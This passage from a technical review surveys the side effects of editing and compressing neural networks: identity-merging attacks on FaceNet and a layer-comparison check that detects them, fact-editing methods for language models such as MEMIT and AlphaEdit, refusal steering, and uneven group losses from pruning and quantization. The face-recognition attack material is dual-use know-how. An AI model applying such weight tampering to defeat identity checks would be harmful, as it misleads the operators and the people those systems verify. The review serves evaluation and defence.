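The choice of targets could make this worse. Zehavi and colleagues describe all ten celebrities as white. If people with similar attributes have similar feature vectors, the ten removed directions could together overlap more with the feature vectors of white bystanders than with those of other bystanders. The paper's results do not show whether this happened.

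In *WIP*, an unpublished draft from May 2026, Khan, Smith and Kulkarni made many more edits to FaceNet. Merging 40 pairs of people reduced benign accuracy from 99.8% to 89.8%. Scattering 40 people reduced it by at most about 3 points. With 57 people scattered, the attack began to fail, and the system again recognised some of the images it was supposed to reject.

Performing 40 merges and scattering 40 people both remove 40 directions, so the number of directions can't explain why merging did so much more harm. The stretch that Zehavi and colleagues add to a merge might explain it, because it increases the part of the feature vector that bystanders share with the merged people, which makes different people look more alike. This would fit Khan and colleagues' observation that the merged networks produced more false matches, but they don't test this explanation.

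Bowditch reports on his website that repeated edits to ArcFace, another widely used face recognition system, first caused a sharp drop in benign accuracy, which then recovered as the edits continued. Other networks may therefore not share FaceNet's gradual decline, and a test run only after many edits could miss much greater damage at an earlier stage.

### Comparing the last layer with an earlier one

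Editing the last layer doesn't change the earlier layers. Khan and colleagues use this to identify affected image pairs without a copy of the original network. If an earlier layer's output indicates that two images show different people but the last layer's output indicates the same person, the last layer may have been altered.

They compare the last layer of FaceNet with the last of its nonlinear layers, which can tell matched from mismatched pairs with 99% accuracy on its own. The check has four steps:

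1. Run 64 matched and 64 mismatched pairs of ordinary images through the network. For each of the two layers, fit one bell curve to the distances between matched images and another to the distances between mismatched images.
2. For a new pair, measure the distance in each layer and read off the height of both curves at that distance. Dividing the height of the mismatched curve by the sum of the two heights gives a score from 0 (same person) to 1 (different people).
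3. Subtract one layer's score from the other's and ignore the sign.
4. Flag the pair if the result is above a limit, chosen so that the check flags only a set share of ordinary pairs.

For example, if the earlier layer gives a pair a score of 0.97 and the last layer gives it 0.02, the difference is 0.95. A limit of 0.8 would flag this pair.

Khan and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 networks, each with one merged pair of people. Its recall is the share of affected image pairs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pairs it flags.

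| False-positive rate | Recall for merged people | False alarms per million ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 92.5% | 100 |
| 0.000016 | 88.9% | 16 |

The strictest setting may be the most useful, because affected pairs are rare in practice. Suppose a system compares a million ordinary pairs and 100 affected ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.001, the check finds about 96 of the affected pairs, but they make up less than a tenth of the alarms. At 0.000016, it finds about 89, which make up about 85% of the alarms.

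The check worked less well for scattered people. In another 1,000 networks, each with four scattered people, recall was 92.0% at a false-positive rate of 0.001 and fell to 82.1% at the strictest setting. Scattering moves some pairs of images much further apart than others, and pairs that move only a little produce a small difference between the layers. Recall also falls as the number of edits in a network grows.

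Look-alikes are harder to protect. The earlier layer separates Morgan Freeman from Scarlett Johansson with high confidence, so its output clearly conflicts with that of a last layer that matches them. If two people resemble each other, the earlier layer may separate them with less confidence or confuse them, and the conflict is weaker. The check also depends on the earlier layers being intact, so it would be unreliable against the changes that Dumford and Scheirer made to the first layer, which affected every layer after it.

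In principle, the same comparison could find bystanders harmed by an edit, since their images would also produce different scores in the two layers. But Khan and colleagues measured recall only for the targeted people. They treated all other pairs as ordinary, so a correct warning about a harmed bystander would have counted as a false alarm.

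## Editing facts in language models

A developer who corrects an outdated fact in a language model, like the attackers who altered FaceNet, wants to change a few answers and keep the others. The most common editing methods use similar low-rank weight changes, but they add a penalty for disturbing a sample of other facts.

### How locate-then-edit methods work

Each block of a language model contains a small network that processes one token at a time. The last weight matrix in that network, $W$, turns a feature vector $k$ into an output $v = Wk$. Researchers who study model editing treat the matrix as a memory, so they call $k$ a key and $v$ a value. The key represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value represents the information the model stores about it.

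Suppose a developer wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York. (Researchers often test with false facts, which a model is unlikely to believe already.) A locate-then-edit method takes three steps:

1. Find the token and layer whose internal values most affect the answer. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name. In Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, researchers usually edit layers 4 to 8.
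2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v$ that makes the model answer "New York" when it replaces the layer's usual output.
3. Solve for a weight change $\Delta$ that makes the layer produce $v$ from the subject's key and disturbs other outputs as little as possible.

ROME, from 2022, edits one fact at a time, and MEMIT, from 2023, can edit thousands together. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write MEMIT's objective as

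$$\min_{\Delta}\;\sum_{i}\|(W+\Delta)k_i-v_i\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j}\|\Delta k_j\|^2.$$

The sum over $i$ covers the new facts and measures how far the edited layer is from producing their values. The sum over $j$ covers the sample of other facts and measures how much the edit changes the layer's outputs for them. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on preserving those outputs.

If the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new facts' keys and values, and the columns of $K_0$ hold the sampled facts' keys, the solution is

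$$\Delta=(V_1-WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}\bigl(K_1K_1^{\top}+\lambda K_0K_0^{\top}\bigr)^{-1}.$$

The factor $V_1-WK_1$ is the difference between the desired outputs and the current ones. Multiplying by $K_1^{\top}$ makes the change act on inputs whose keys overlap with the edited keys. The inverse weakens the change along directions in which the keys of the new or sampled facts have large components.

### Why facts outside the sample are not protected

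According to *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the sample usually consists of 100,000 random facts from Wikipedia. The objective doesn't include facts outside the sample, so each one's protection depends on how closely its key resembles the keys of the sampled facts.

For a single new fact with key $k$, let $r=v-Wk$ be the wanted shift in the layer's output, and let $C=\lambda K_0K_0^{\top}$. The output for another fact with key $q$ then shifts by

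$$\Delta q=r\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}q}{1+k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

This is the overlap between feature vectors from earlier, rescaled by $C^{-1}$. Suppose keys have two features, and the sampled facts use the first far more than the second, so $C$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1. The edited fact has key (1, 1). The next table shows each output's shift as a share of the wanted shift.

| Fact | Key | Smallest edit, no penalty | With the penalty |
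|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | (1, 1) | 100% | 91% |
| Fact similar to the sample | (1, 0) | 50% | 0.9% |
| Fact unlike the sample | (0, 1) | 50% | 90% |

The penalty almost completely protects the fact that resembles the sample by pushing the edit into the other feature, so the fact unlike the sample moves almost twice as far as it would have without the penalty. The penalty doesn't guarantee protection for any individual fact, even a sampled one, because the objective limits only the sum of the sampled facts' squared shifts.

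### AlphaEdit and its guarantee

AlphaEdit replaces the penalty with a constraint. It computes a matrix $P$ that removes from any key all the directions that the sampled keys use, so $PK_0=0$. It then adds $\Delta P$ to the weights instead of $\Delta$, which gives

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0.$$

The layer's output stays exactly the same for every sampled key and every weighted sum of sampled keys, however large the edit is. The allowed changes form what mathematicians call the null space of $K_0$. Within it, AlphaEdit minimises

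$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2,$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited earlier. The extra terms keep the change small and protect those earlier edits. The solution is

$$\Delta P=(V_1-WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}P\bigl(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I\bigr)^{-1}.$$

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that the constraint also weakens the edit if the edited fact's key lies mostly in the protected directions.

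In practice, the guarantee is only approximate. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that the sampled keys typically use every direction at least a little, in which case only a zero change satisfies the constraint exactly. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^{\top}$, which measures how heavily the sample uses it, is below 0.01. Sampled facts that use such a direction slightly can still change. In the two-feature example, treating the second feature as unused would make the fact with key (0, 1) shift exactly as far as the edited fact.

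Liu, Liu and Li measured how much the layer's outputs for the sampled facts changed over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3. Under AlphaEdit, the change kept growing and was often larger than under MEMIT. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), such leakage also occurs because a finite sample provides only an estimate of the directions that a model's knowledge uses.

### How researchers score an edit

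*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual scores with the Eiffel Tower edit. Each score is the share of prompts on which the model gives the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative.

| Score | Example prompt | Desired answer | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Eiffel Tower is located in" | New York | Paris |
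| Generalisation | "Eiffel Tower stands in" | New York | Paris |
| Locality | "The Louvre Museum is located in" | Paris | New York |

This comparison is lenient, because an edited model could output Berlin as the Louvre's location and still pass, provided that it assigned Paris a higher probability than New York. Other researchers require the model to produce the listed answer exactly. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that an unedited Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights scored 85.8% by comparison and 14.8% by exact match on the same locality questions. Locality scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same scoring rule.

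By the lenient rule, AlphaEdit preserved more locality than MEMIT but still did considerable damage. On CounterFact, a standard set of false facts, 2,000 AlphaEdit edits lowered Llama 3's locality from 89.48% to 67.88%, while MEMIT lowered it to 51.56%. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports a similar 68.96% for AlphaEdit. It also reports that locality fell from 85.12% to 59.97% in a smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights.

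### Locality scores that miss changes

A locality question can reveal lost knowledge only if the model could answer it correctly before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama 3 on 2,000 locality questions from each of two datasets, and used another language model to check whether its answers agreed with the listed ones. Only 33% of its answers agreed on ZsRE, a dataset of ordinary factual questions.

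| Dataset | Llama 3's own answer | Share of questions | Exact match | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | agrees with the listed one | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| ZsRE | disagrees | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% |
| CounterFact | agrees with the listed one | 51% | 35.7% | 97.6% |
| CounterFact | disagrees | 49% | 0.0% | 81.2% |

For CounterFact, the lenient score is the comparison described above. For ZsRE, it is token accuracy, the share of the listed answer's tokens that the model predicts when given the correct tokens before them. A model given "Massachusetts" can easily continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was, which helps explain how Llama 3 scored 37.6% on questions it had answered wrongly. Exact match, by contrast, rejects correct answers that are worded differently, such as "MIT".

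Liu, Xu and colleagues then tested whether the scores respond to damage. They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 together with MEMIT and repeated this with five values of $\lambda$, from strong preservation to weak. They also proposed a measure that doesn't need a listed answer. It compares the $k$ most likely next tokens after a question before the edit, $S_k$, with those after it, $S_k^*$:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap}=\frac{|S_k\cap S_k^*|}{k}.$$

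If four of the five most likely tokens are the same, the top-5 overlap is 80%. The next table gives the results on CounterFact. Its second column is the average shift in layer 4's output for the sampled facts.

| $\lambda$ | Shift in layer 4 | Exact match | Comparison | Top-1 overlap | Top-5 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 0 | 21.3% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
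| 1,500,000 | 0.000029 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| 150,000 | 0.001 | 23.8% | 89.2% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 0.023 | 23.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 74.8% | 73.8% |
| 1,500 | 0.068 | 23.1% | 87.2% | 74.3% | 72.3% | 71.2% |
| 150 | 0.084 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 74.1% | 71.8% | 70.8% |

As preservation weakened, top-1 overlap fell by 26 points, but the comparison score changed by only 2.6 points and exact match showed no clear trend. At the usual setting, the most likely first token changed for almost a quarter of the questions, while the comparison score fell by only 1.6 points.

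On ZsRE, the accuracy scores even improved after editing:

| $\lambda$ | Exact match | Token accuracy | Top-1 overlap | Top-5 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 0.2% | 38.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 0.6% | 39.4% | 82.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| 150,000 | 3.6% | 42.2% | 56.0% | 72.7% | 76.5% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 5.2% | 43.4% | 43.6% | 65.4% | 70.3% |
| 1,500 | 4.6% | 43.1% | 38.4% | 60.1% | 66.8% |
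| 150 | 4.8% | 42.9% | 29.4% | 52.7% | 59.7% |

The edits probably made the model reply in the dataset's short format, which would raise both accuracy scores without adding any knowledge. The format change would also lower the overlap, which is measured only on the first token of the reply. A model that starts its reply with "Hugo" instead of "The" may have lost no knowledge. Lower overlap shows that behaviour has changed, but a tester has to read the full answers to find out whether they got worse.

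Lenient accuracy scoring can still detect damage when it is large enough. When Liu, Xu and colleagues repeated the CounterFact test on Qwen2.5, the comparison score fell steadily from 85.8% to 68.5% as preservation weakened.

The choice of score also affects which method looks best. Liu, Xu and colleagues ranked ten editing methods by each score on both datasets and measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.97 for top-1 overlap, 0.28 for exact match and −0.09 for the lenient scores. AlphaEdit and MEMIT nearly tied on CounterFact under the comparison score, at 87.2% and 87.7%, but their top-1 overlaps were 71.2% and 76.8%. WISE had the highest top-1 overlap on CounterFact, 97.7%, but its efficacy was only 18.0%, so it preserved other answers mostly by failing to make the edits.

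Another way to measure off-target effects is to count new errors directly. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) defines locality as the share of previously correct off-target answers that remain correct. The model writes its answers freely, without being given any correct tokens. In tests on medical images, LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, corrected the target answers very reliably, but its locality was exceptionally poor.

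### Other questions about the edited subject

Standard locality questions are about subjects other than the edited one, such as the Louvre when the edit is about the Eiffel Tower. Wang and colleagues also asked about unrelated properties of the edited subject, such as the tower's colour. In another test, they put a sentence stating the new fact before a question about a different subject. They edited one fact at a time in GPT-J, using 1,683 factual statements. The next table shows how often the model ranked the true answer above the inserted one.

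| Question | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 82.43% | 79.45% | 82.52% | 81.49% |
| Another subject, after a sentence stating the new fact | 61.99% | 30.42% | 30.55% | 39.79% |
| Unrelated property of the edited subject | 79.73% | 11.94% | 17.44% | 27.68% |

A ROME edit does almost no harm by the usual locality score, but the model then gets most questions about the edited subject wrong. For example, after an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in New York, the model tends to answer "New York" when asked what colour the tower is.

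A language model processes text from left to right, so the key at the end of "Eiffel Tower" doesn't depend on the words that follow. A prompt about the tower's location and one about its builder produce the same key if both start with "Eiffel Tower", so the edit shifts the layer's output equally for both. Protecting other subjects' keys can't prevent this.

Later layers then use attention, which controls how much each token draws on earlier ones, to pick out the property that the question is about. Wang and colleagues found that edited models attend too strongly to the edited subject. When they restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the inserted answer fell by 54.0% on one of the two tasks and 89.6% on the other. This is good evidence that misplaced attention causes much of the damage. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) raises the possibility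 that ROME and MEMIT work mainly by redirecting attention and leave the stored knowledge in place. If so, this side effect may be hard to remove without also weakening the edit.

### Ripple effects on related facts

Editing a fact in a language model should change some related answers and leave others the same. If an edit changes who a company's chief executive is, for example, the answer to where the chief executive was born should change, but the company's founding date should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both outcomes in GPT-J. The paper counted a fact as disturbed if the model had it right before the edit and wrong afterwards.

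| Method | Dependent facts correctly updated | Other facts disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.47% | 65.92% |
| MEMIT | 58.17% | 65.85% |
| PMET | 58.93% | 66.28% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.83% | 71.19% |
| GLAME | 68.23% | 54.46% |
| Average | 62.53% | 64.74% |

On average, an edit failed to update more than a third of the facts that depended on it and produced new errors in almost two thirds of those that should have stayed the same. The share of correct facts lost may be higher, because the total for the second figure includes facts the model already had wrong, which can't become new errors.

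AlphaEdit disturbed the most facts despite its guarantee. This is less surprising for facts about the edited subject, because protecting that subject's key would also block the edit. Huang and colleagues found that disturbance rises with the similarity between a fact's key and the edited key, as the overlap formula predicts, although they call this evidence correlational.

They also developed a method that sets the new values for related facts together and rejects edits with too high an estimated risk. On Llama 3, it raised two preservation scores from AlphaEdit's 55.7% and 41.4% to 72.4% and 63.8%, but the share of requested edits that succeeded fell from 99.2% to 96.2%.

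### Many edits in sequence

Developers who keep a model up to date have to edit it repeatedly, and the damage accumulates. Fang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in a sequence of smaller batches, and got 65.65% efficacy and 51.56% locality. Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 edits with MEMIT all at once and got 97.4% efficacy and 87.7% locality. The experiments may differ in other details, but the gap is so large that most of the damage probably came from editing in sequence.

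Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derived limits on how fast the norm of the edited weights can grow over $t$ edits:

| Treatment of earlier edits | Largest possible growth in the norm |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | proportional to $t$ |
| Penalise disturbing them | proportional to $1+\log t$ |
| Match the result of making all edits together | constant |

If an editing method doesn't account for earlier edits, every step can be equally large, and steps in similar directions add up. Penalising changes to earlier edits adds their keys to the matrix that the method inverts to compute each step. This matrix grows in proportion to the number of edits $t$, so the largest possible step shrinks like $1/t$, and the sum of such steps grows like $\log t$. Liu, Liu and colleagues' own method sets the weights at each step to those that a single joint edit of all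 the facts so far would have produced.

These limits assume that the keys and the required shifts stay bounded. Both can grow once a model starts to break down, so the limits don't rule out a sudden collapse. With one version of MEMIT, the norm grew dramatically after about 6,000 edits, and accuracy on a sentiment classification test fell sharply at the same point.

Estimates of when AlphaEdit fails differ. Liu, Liu and colleagues made one edit at a time to Llama 3 and found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 edits and got worse after about 5,000. They appear to have made 100 edits per update, so 3,000 edits would have changed the weights only 30 times, which may explain the difference. They also found that large numbers of edits reduced accuracy on general language tasks and impaired the model's refusal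 behaviour.

The joint-equivalent method lasted longer. In the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, its success rate fell from 98.8% after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 91.3% after 10,000. Over the same edits, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. Locality, which this study scored strictly, fell by more than a fifth, from 11.3% to 8.8%, and a developer who tracked only MMLU would have missed most of that loss.

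### Harmless prompts close to a repair

A similar gap appears when developers change a model's activations (the outputs of its inner layers) instead of its weights. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods for making a model refuse harmful requests that it had previously answered. The side effects of these methods raise the same measurement problem as those of weight changes.

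For each of 50 failures per model, they wrote ten harmless prompts that resembled the harmful one. Five kept its structure, and five reused its key words in a harmless context. They then measured how many of these prompts the model still answered without refusing. A method called CAST, which steers the model towards refusal only when its activations match a chosen pattern, gave these results:

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Harmless similar prompts not refused |
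|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 68.28% → 68.21% | 97.1% → 70.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 58.40% → 57.88% | 98.8% → 76.8% |

In Llama, general-knowledge accuracy fell by 0.07 points, while the score on similar harmless prompts fell by 26.3. In Mistral 7B, by contrast, a method called AlphaSteer lowered MMLU accuracy by 10.29 points but the score on similar harmless prompts by only 3.4. Testing only the prompts closest to a repair can therefore also miss most of the damage.

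## Unequal losses from pruning and quantization

Pruning sets weights to zero, and quantization rounds them. Neither is meant to change the network's output on any particular inputs. Engineers usually accept a compressed network if its average accuracy stays close to the original's, but accuracy can still fall much more for one class or group of people than for the rest.

### The size of the change

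Pruning 90% of a network's weights is not a small change, even when it has little effect on average accuracy. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the largest lies four standard deviations out, and pruning removes the smallest weights first. The norm of the change, as a share of the norm of all the weights, is then:

| Compression | Relative size of the change |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.9% |
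| Rounding to 4 bits | 16% |
| Pruning 50% of weights | 27% |
| Pruning 90% of weights | 75% |
| Pruning 95% of weights | 85% |

Networks can tolerate such heavy pruning partly because engineers often prune gradually during training, which lets the remaining weights adjust. Experiments that prune this way compare separately trained networks, so they don't show how perturbing the weights of one finished network affects it. Engineers more often quantize after training, which is closer to perturbing a finished network.

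### Which classes lose most

Much of the research on unequal losses builds on *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019). Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks for each level of pruning, because even networks trained in the same way differ somewhat in their accuracy on each class. For every network and class, they subtracted the network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They then used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, to check whether this difference changed between the uncompressed and compressed networks. The test therefore detects classes whose accuracy falls by more or less than overall accuracy, rather than every class whose accuracy falls.

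The next table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes that changed differently from the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| Pruning 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| Pruning 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| Pruning 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| Pruning 90% | 72.60% | 637 |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 |
| Rounding to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 |

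Some of these classes did better than the average, but the losses were larger than the gains. The lowest counts are weak evidence, since chance alone would produce about 50 affected classes at the 5% threshold. Pruning affected one or two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10.

Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantization damages classes less unequally than pruning. But they compared it with 90% pruning, which also lowered overall accuracy by four percentage points. At the same overall accuracy of 76.46%, 8-bit quantization affected more classes than 30% pruning.

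They also examined images on which the most common answer differed between pruned and unpruned networks. Even unpruned networks classified only 39.81% of these images correctly, compared with 76.75% of all test images. The 85 people who inspected a sample found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of these images and 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of these images required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Small margins would explain why the answers changed, and some of the images had no clear right answer.

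### Older men in CelebA

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, applied the same approach to groups of people. They trained ResNet-18 to decide whether a celebrity in a photo has blond hair, using the CelebA dataset, which also labels each person as male or not and young or not. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the error rate for older men (male and not young) rose by 49%.

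The ranking of groups depends on whether we measure the increase in errors in relative terms or in percentage points. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

| Group | Error rate before pruning | Relative increase | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30% | 24.6% | 1.3 |
| Women | 7.15% | 24.7% | 1.8 |
| Men | 2.37% | 24.5% | 0.6 |
| Young people | 5.17% | 20.6% | 1.1 |
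| Older people | 5.73% | 35.8% | 2.1 |
| Young men | 2.28% | 8.0% | 0.2 |
| Older men | 2.50% | 49.1% | 1.2 |

Older men had the largest relative increase in error rate, but they lost slightly fewer accuracy points than the average person. Their error rate after pruning was about 3.7%, compared with 6.6% overall, so a tester who tracked worst-group accuracy would not have noticed the increase. Older women probably lost the most points. Older people lost 2.1 points on average and older men lost 1.2, so older women must have lost more than 2.1.

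Hooker and colleagues argue that pruning loses accuracy on rare attributes to preserve overall accuracy. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. This explanation doesn't fit the main result for older men very well, which is that the rate at which the network wrongly labels them blond rose from 1.1% to 2.3%. These false positives occur only on men who are not blond, and such men are common in the data. Grey hair that looks blond could be part of the reason, but the experiment didn't test this.

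### Why some groups might lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a theory based on how sensitive each group's loss is to the weights. Let $R(a)$ be the increase in the average loss of group $a$ after pruning, and let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the weights. They show that

$$R(a)\le\|g_a\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|+\tfrac12\,\lambda(H_a)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2+O(\|\Delta\theta\|^3).$$

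Here $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss. The Hessian $H_a$ contains the loss's second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and $\lambda(H_a)$ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The last term covers everything that grows with the cube of the change or faster. The result comes from expanding the loss around the trained weights and assuming the change points in the worst direction for each term.

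Small groups can have large gradients because training minimises the average loss over everyone. At a minimum, the gradient of the overall loss is zero, but the groups' own gradients only have to cancel. With two groups of $n_a$ and $n_b$ examples,

$$n_a\,g_a+n_b\,g_b=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|g_b\|=\frac{n_a}{n_b}\,\|g_a\|.$$

If group $a$ has 90% of the examples, the gradient for group $b$ is nine times as long.

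The curvature depends on how close a group's examples are to the decision boundary, where the network is undecided between two answers. For a classifier with two classes that gives an example probability $f$, Tran and colleagues show that the curvature is at most the group's average of

$$f(1-f)\,\|\nabla f\|^2+|f-y|\,\lambda(\nabla^2 f),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, 0 or 1. The factor $f(1-f)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. The second term grows with the network's error. Groups with thin margins or many errors can therefore have higher curvature, which agrees with the earlier calculation in which random noise mostly changed the answers of a rare class with thin margins.

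These proofs establish only upper limits on a group's loss, so the group with the higher limit may not lose more, because pruning may move the weights in a direction that hardly affects that group. The cubic term is also hard to ignore when the change is 75% as long as the weight vector. The result about group size holds for two groups at an exact minimum. With three or more groups, a small group can have a small gradient while the other groups' gradients cancel one another. Finally, the theory concerns loss, and a group's loss can rise without any change in the model's answers for that group.

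The evidence linking gradients and curvature to accuracy is correlational. Tran and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to predict ethnicity from face photos and repeated the experiment ten times. Groups with larger gradients and curvature had lower accuracy. As pruning increased, accuracy for white people, who made up 42% of the data, stayed level or rose, while accuracy for the smallest group (7%) dropped sharply. Ethnicity defined the groups and was also the label the network predicted, so a pruned network that guessed the most common label more often would produce the same pattern, whatever the gradients were.

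### Speech and medical images

Speech recognition provides a cleaner test, because the network transcribes words and doesn't predict the speaker's group. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, compressed OpenAI's Whisper models after training and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Pruning half the weights of the largest model changed it as follows:

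| Speakers | Change in word error rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Black | +7.89 |
| Middle Eastern | +1.50 |
| Pacific Islander | +1.47 |
| Asian | +0.43 |
| Hispanic | +0.38 |
| White | −0.03 |

The gap between Black speakers, the worst-served group, and Asian speakers, the best-served, grew by 111%, from about 6.7 to 14.2 points. If correcting one error takes five seconds, the difference in correction time grows from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. A slower, more thorough method of choosing words reduced the growth to 86%. Differences in background noise didn't explain the gap between groups, although the check did not cover echo or distortion. The significance tests treated the 26,471 recordings as independent, but only 593 people made them, so the tests overestimate how certain the results are.

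Compression can also cause failures that a word error rate describes poorly. When Ginjala and colleagues rounded the smallest Whisper model to 4 bits, it more often got stuck repeating phrases or produced far too much text. These failures rose from 8 to 41 of 648 recordings for speakers with a Yoruba accent, and from 3 to 20 of 66 for speakers with a Kanuri accent. The largest model showed no significant increase for any accent.

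In medical imaging, average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls for one group. *FairQuant* (Woergaard and Selvan, 2026) tested a small network, DeiT-Tiny, on the ISIC 2019 set of skin images and grouped patients by recorded sex (female, male or unknown).

| Weights | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 81.3% | 81.0% | 0.8 points |
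| 8 bits | 81.3% | 81.0% | 0.7 points |
| 4 bits | 81.4% | 79.1% | 5.7 points |

At 4 bits, the best group's accuracy rose to about 84.8%, which offset the loss in the worst group. The published table doesn't identify the groups, so the gap might involve patients with no recorded sex. Woergaard and Selvan also developed a method that uses more bits for the weights most important to any one group. With further training, it raised worst-group accuracy to 82.9% at an average of about 5 bits. Some of this gain may come from the extra training, which the plain 4-bit network didn't get.

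### Stereotyped preferences in language models

Studies of compressed language models often measure social bias, which is different from accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, but a stereotype test may offer two possible answers and count how often the model prefers the stereotyped one. A change in this preference isn't necessarily a new error. A lower score isn't always an improvement either, because a model damaged enough to choose at random would prefer the stereotyped answer only half the time.

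In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three language models with 8 to 9 billion weights. One of their tests, WinoBias, measures whether a model associates occupations with men or women. Rounding Llama 3.1's weights to 3 bits with a method called OmniQuant increased stereotyped preferences by about 6 points on the male examples and reduced them by about 4 on the female ones, with almost no change in the total. Removing 15% of the model's layers changed the two scores by about +7 and −9 points. Someone who looked only at the total would have missed these changes in bias.

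Smaller groups can shift even more, but the estimates become unreliable. After one form of pruning, Llama's stereotyped preference on items about secretaries fell by 53 points, while the total fell by 2. The 95% confidence interval for secretaries was a fall of 14 to 78 points. In another test, preferences about Down's syndrome rose by 37.5 points in a pruned Qwen model, with an interval from −17 to +74, so the true change could have been zero.

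Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found similar cancellation in 50 quantized versions of ten models. In some cases, 13–14% of responses on tests with fixed answers, and 21% in conversations judged by another language model, switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the total score. Changes for particular groups ranged from a 14.1% fall in biased responses about short people to an 18.6% rise for men, though these extremes come from different models. In the quantized versions of one 14-billion-weight model, biased responses fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men.

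Responses on which the model was uncertain were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, as we would expect if their margins are thin. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more responses changed. This supports a causal link, although the training may have altered the models in other ways. Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones.

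### When compression doesn't widen gaps

Rounding to 8 bits usually has little effect on gaps between groups. It changed 2% of the bias scores that Hua and colleagues tested, compared with 9–13% for the 4-bit methods. In the Whisper experiments, only 7 of 427 group results changed significantly at 8 bits, and most of those were for accents with about 100 recordings or fewer. The most obvious difference is that 4-bit rounding moves the weights farther, about 18 times as far in the bell-curve example.

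Accuracy gaps can also narrow because the group with the highest accuracy has more to lose. Woergaard and Selvan tested the TinyViT network on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of skin photos grouped by skin type. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the gap between groups from 12.6 points to 1.9, but only because average accuracy fell from 56.3% to 3.0%.

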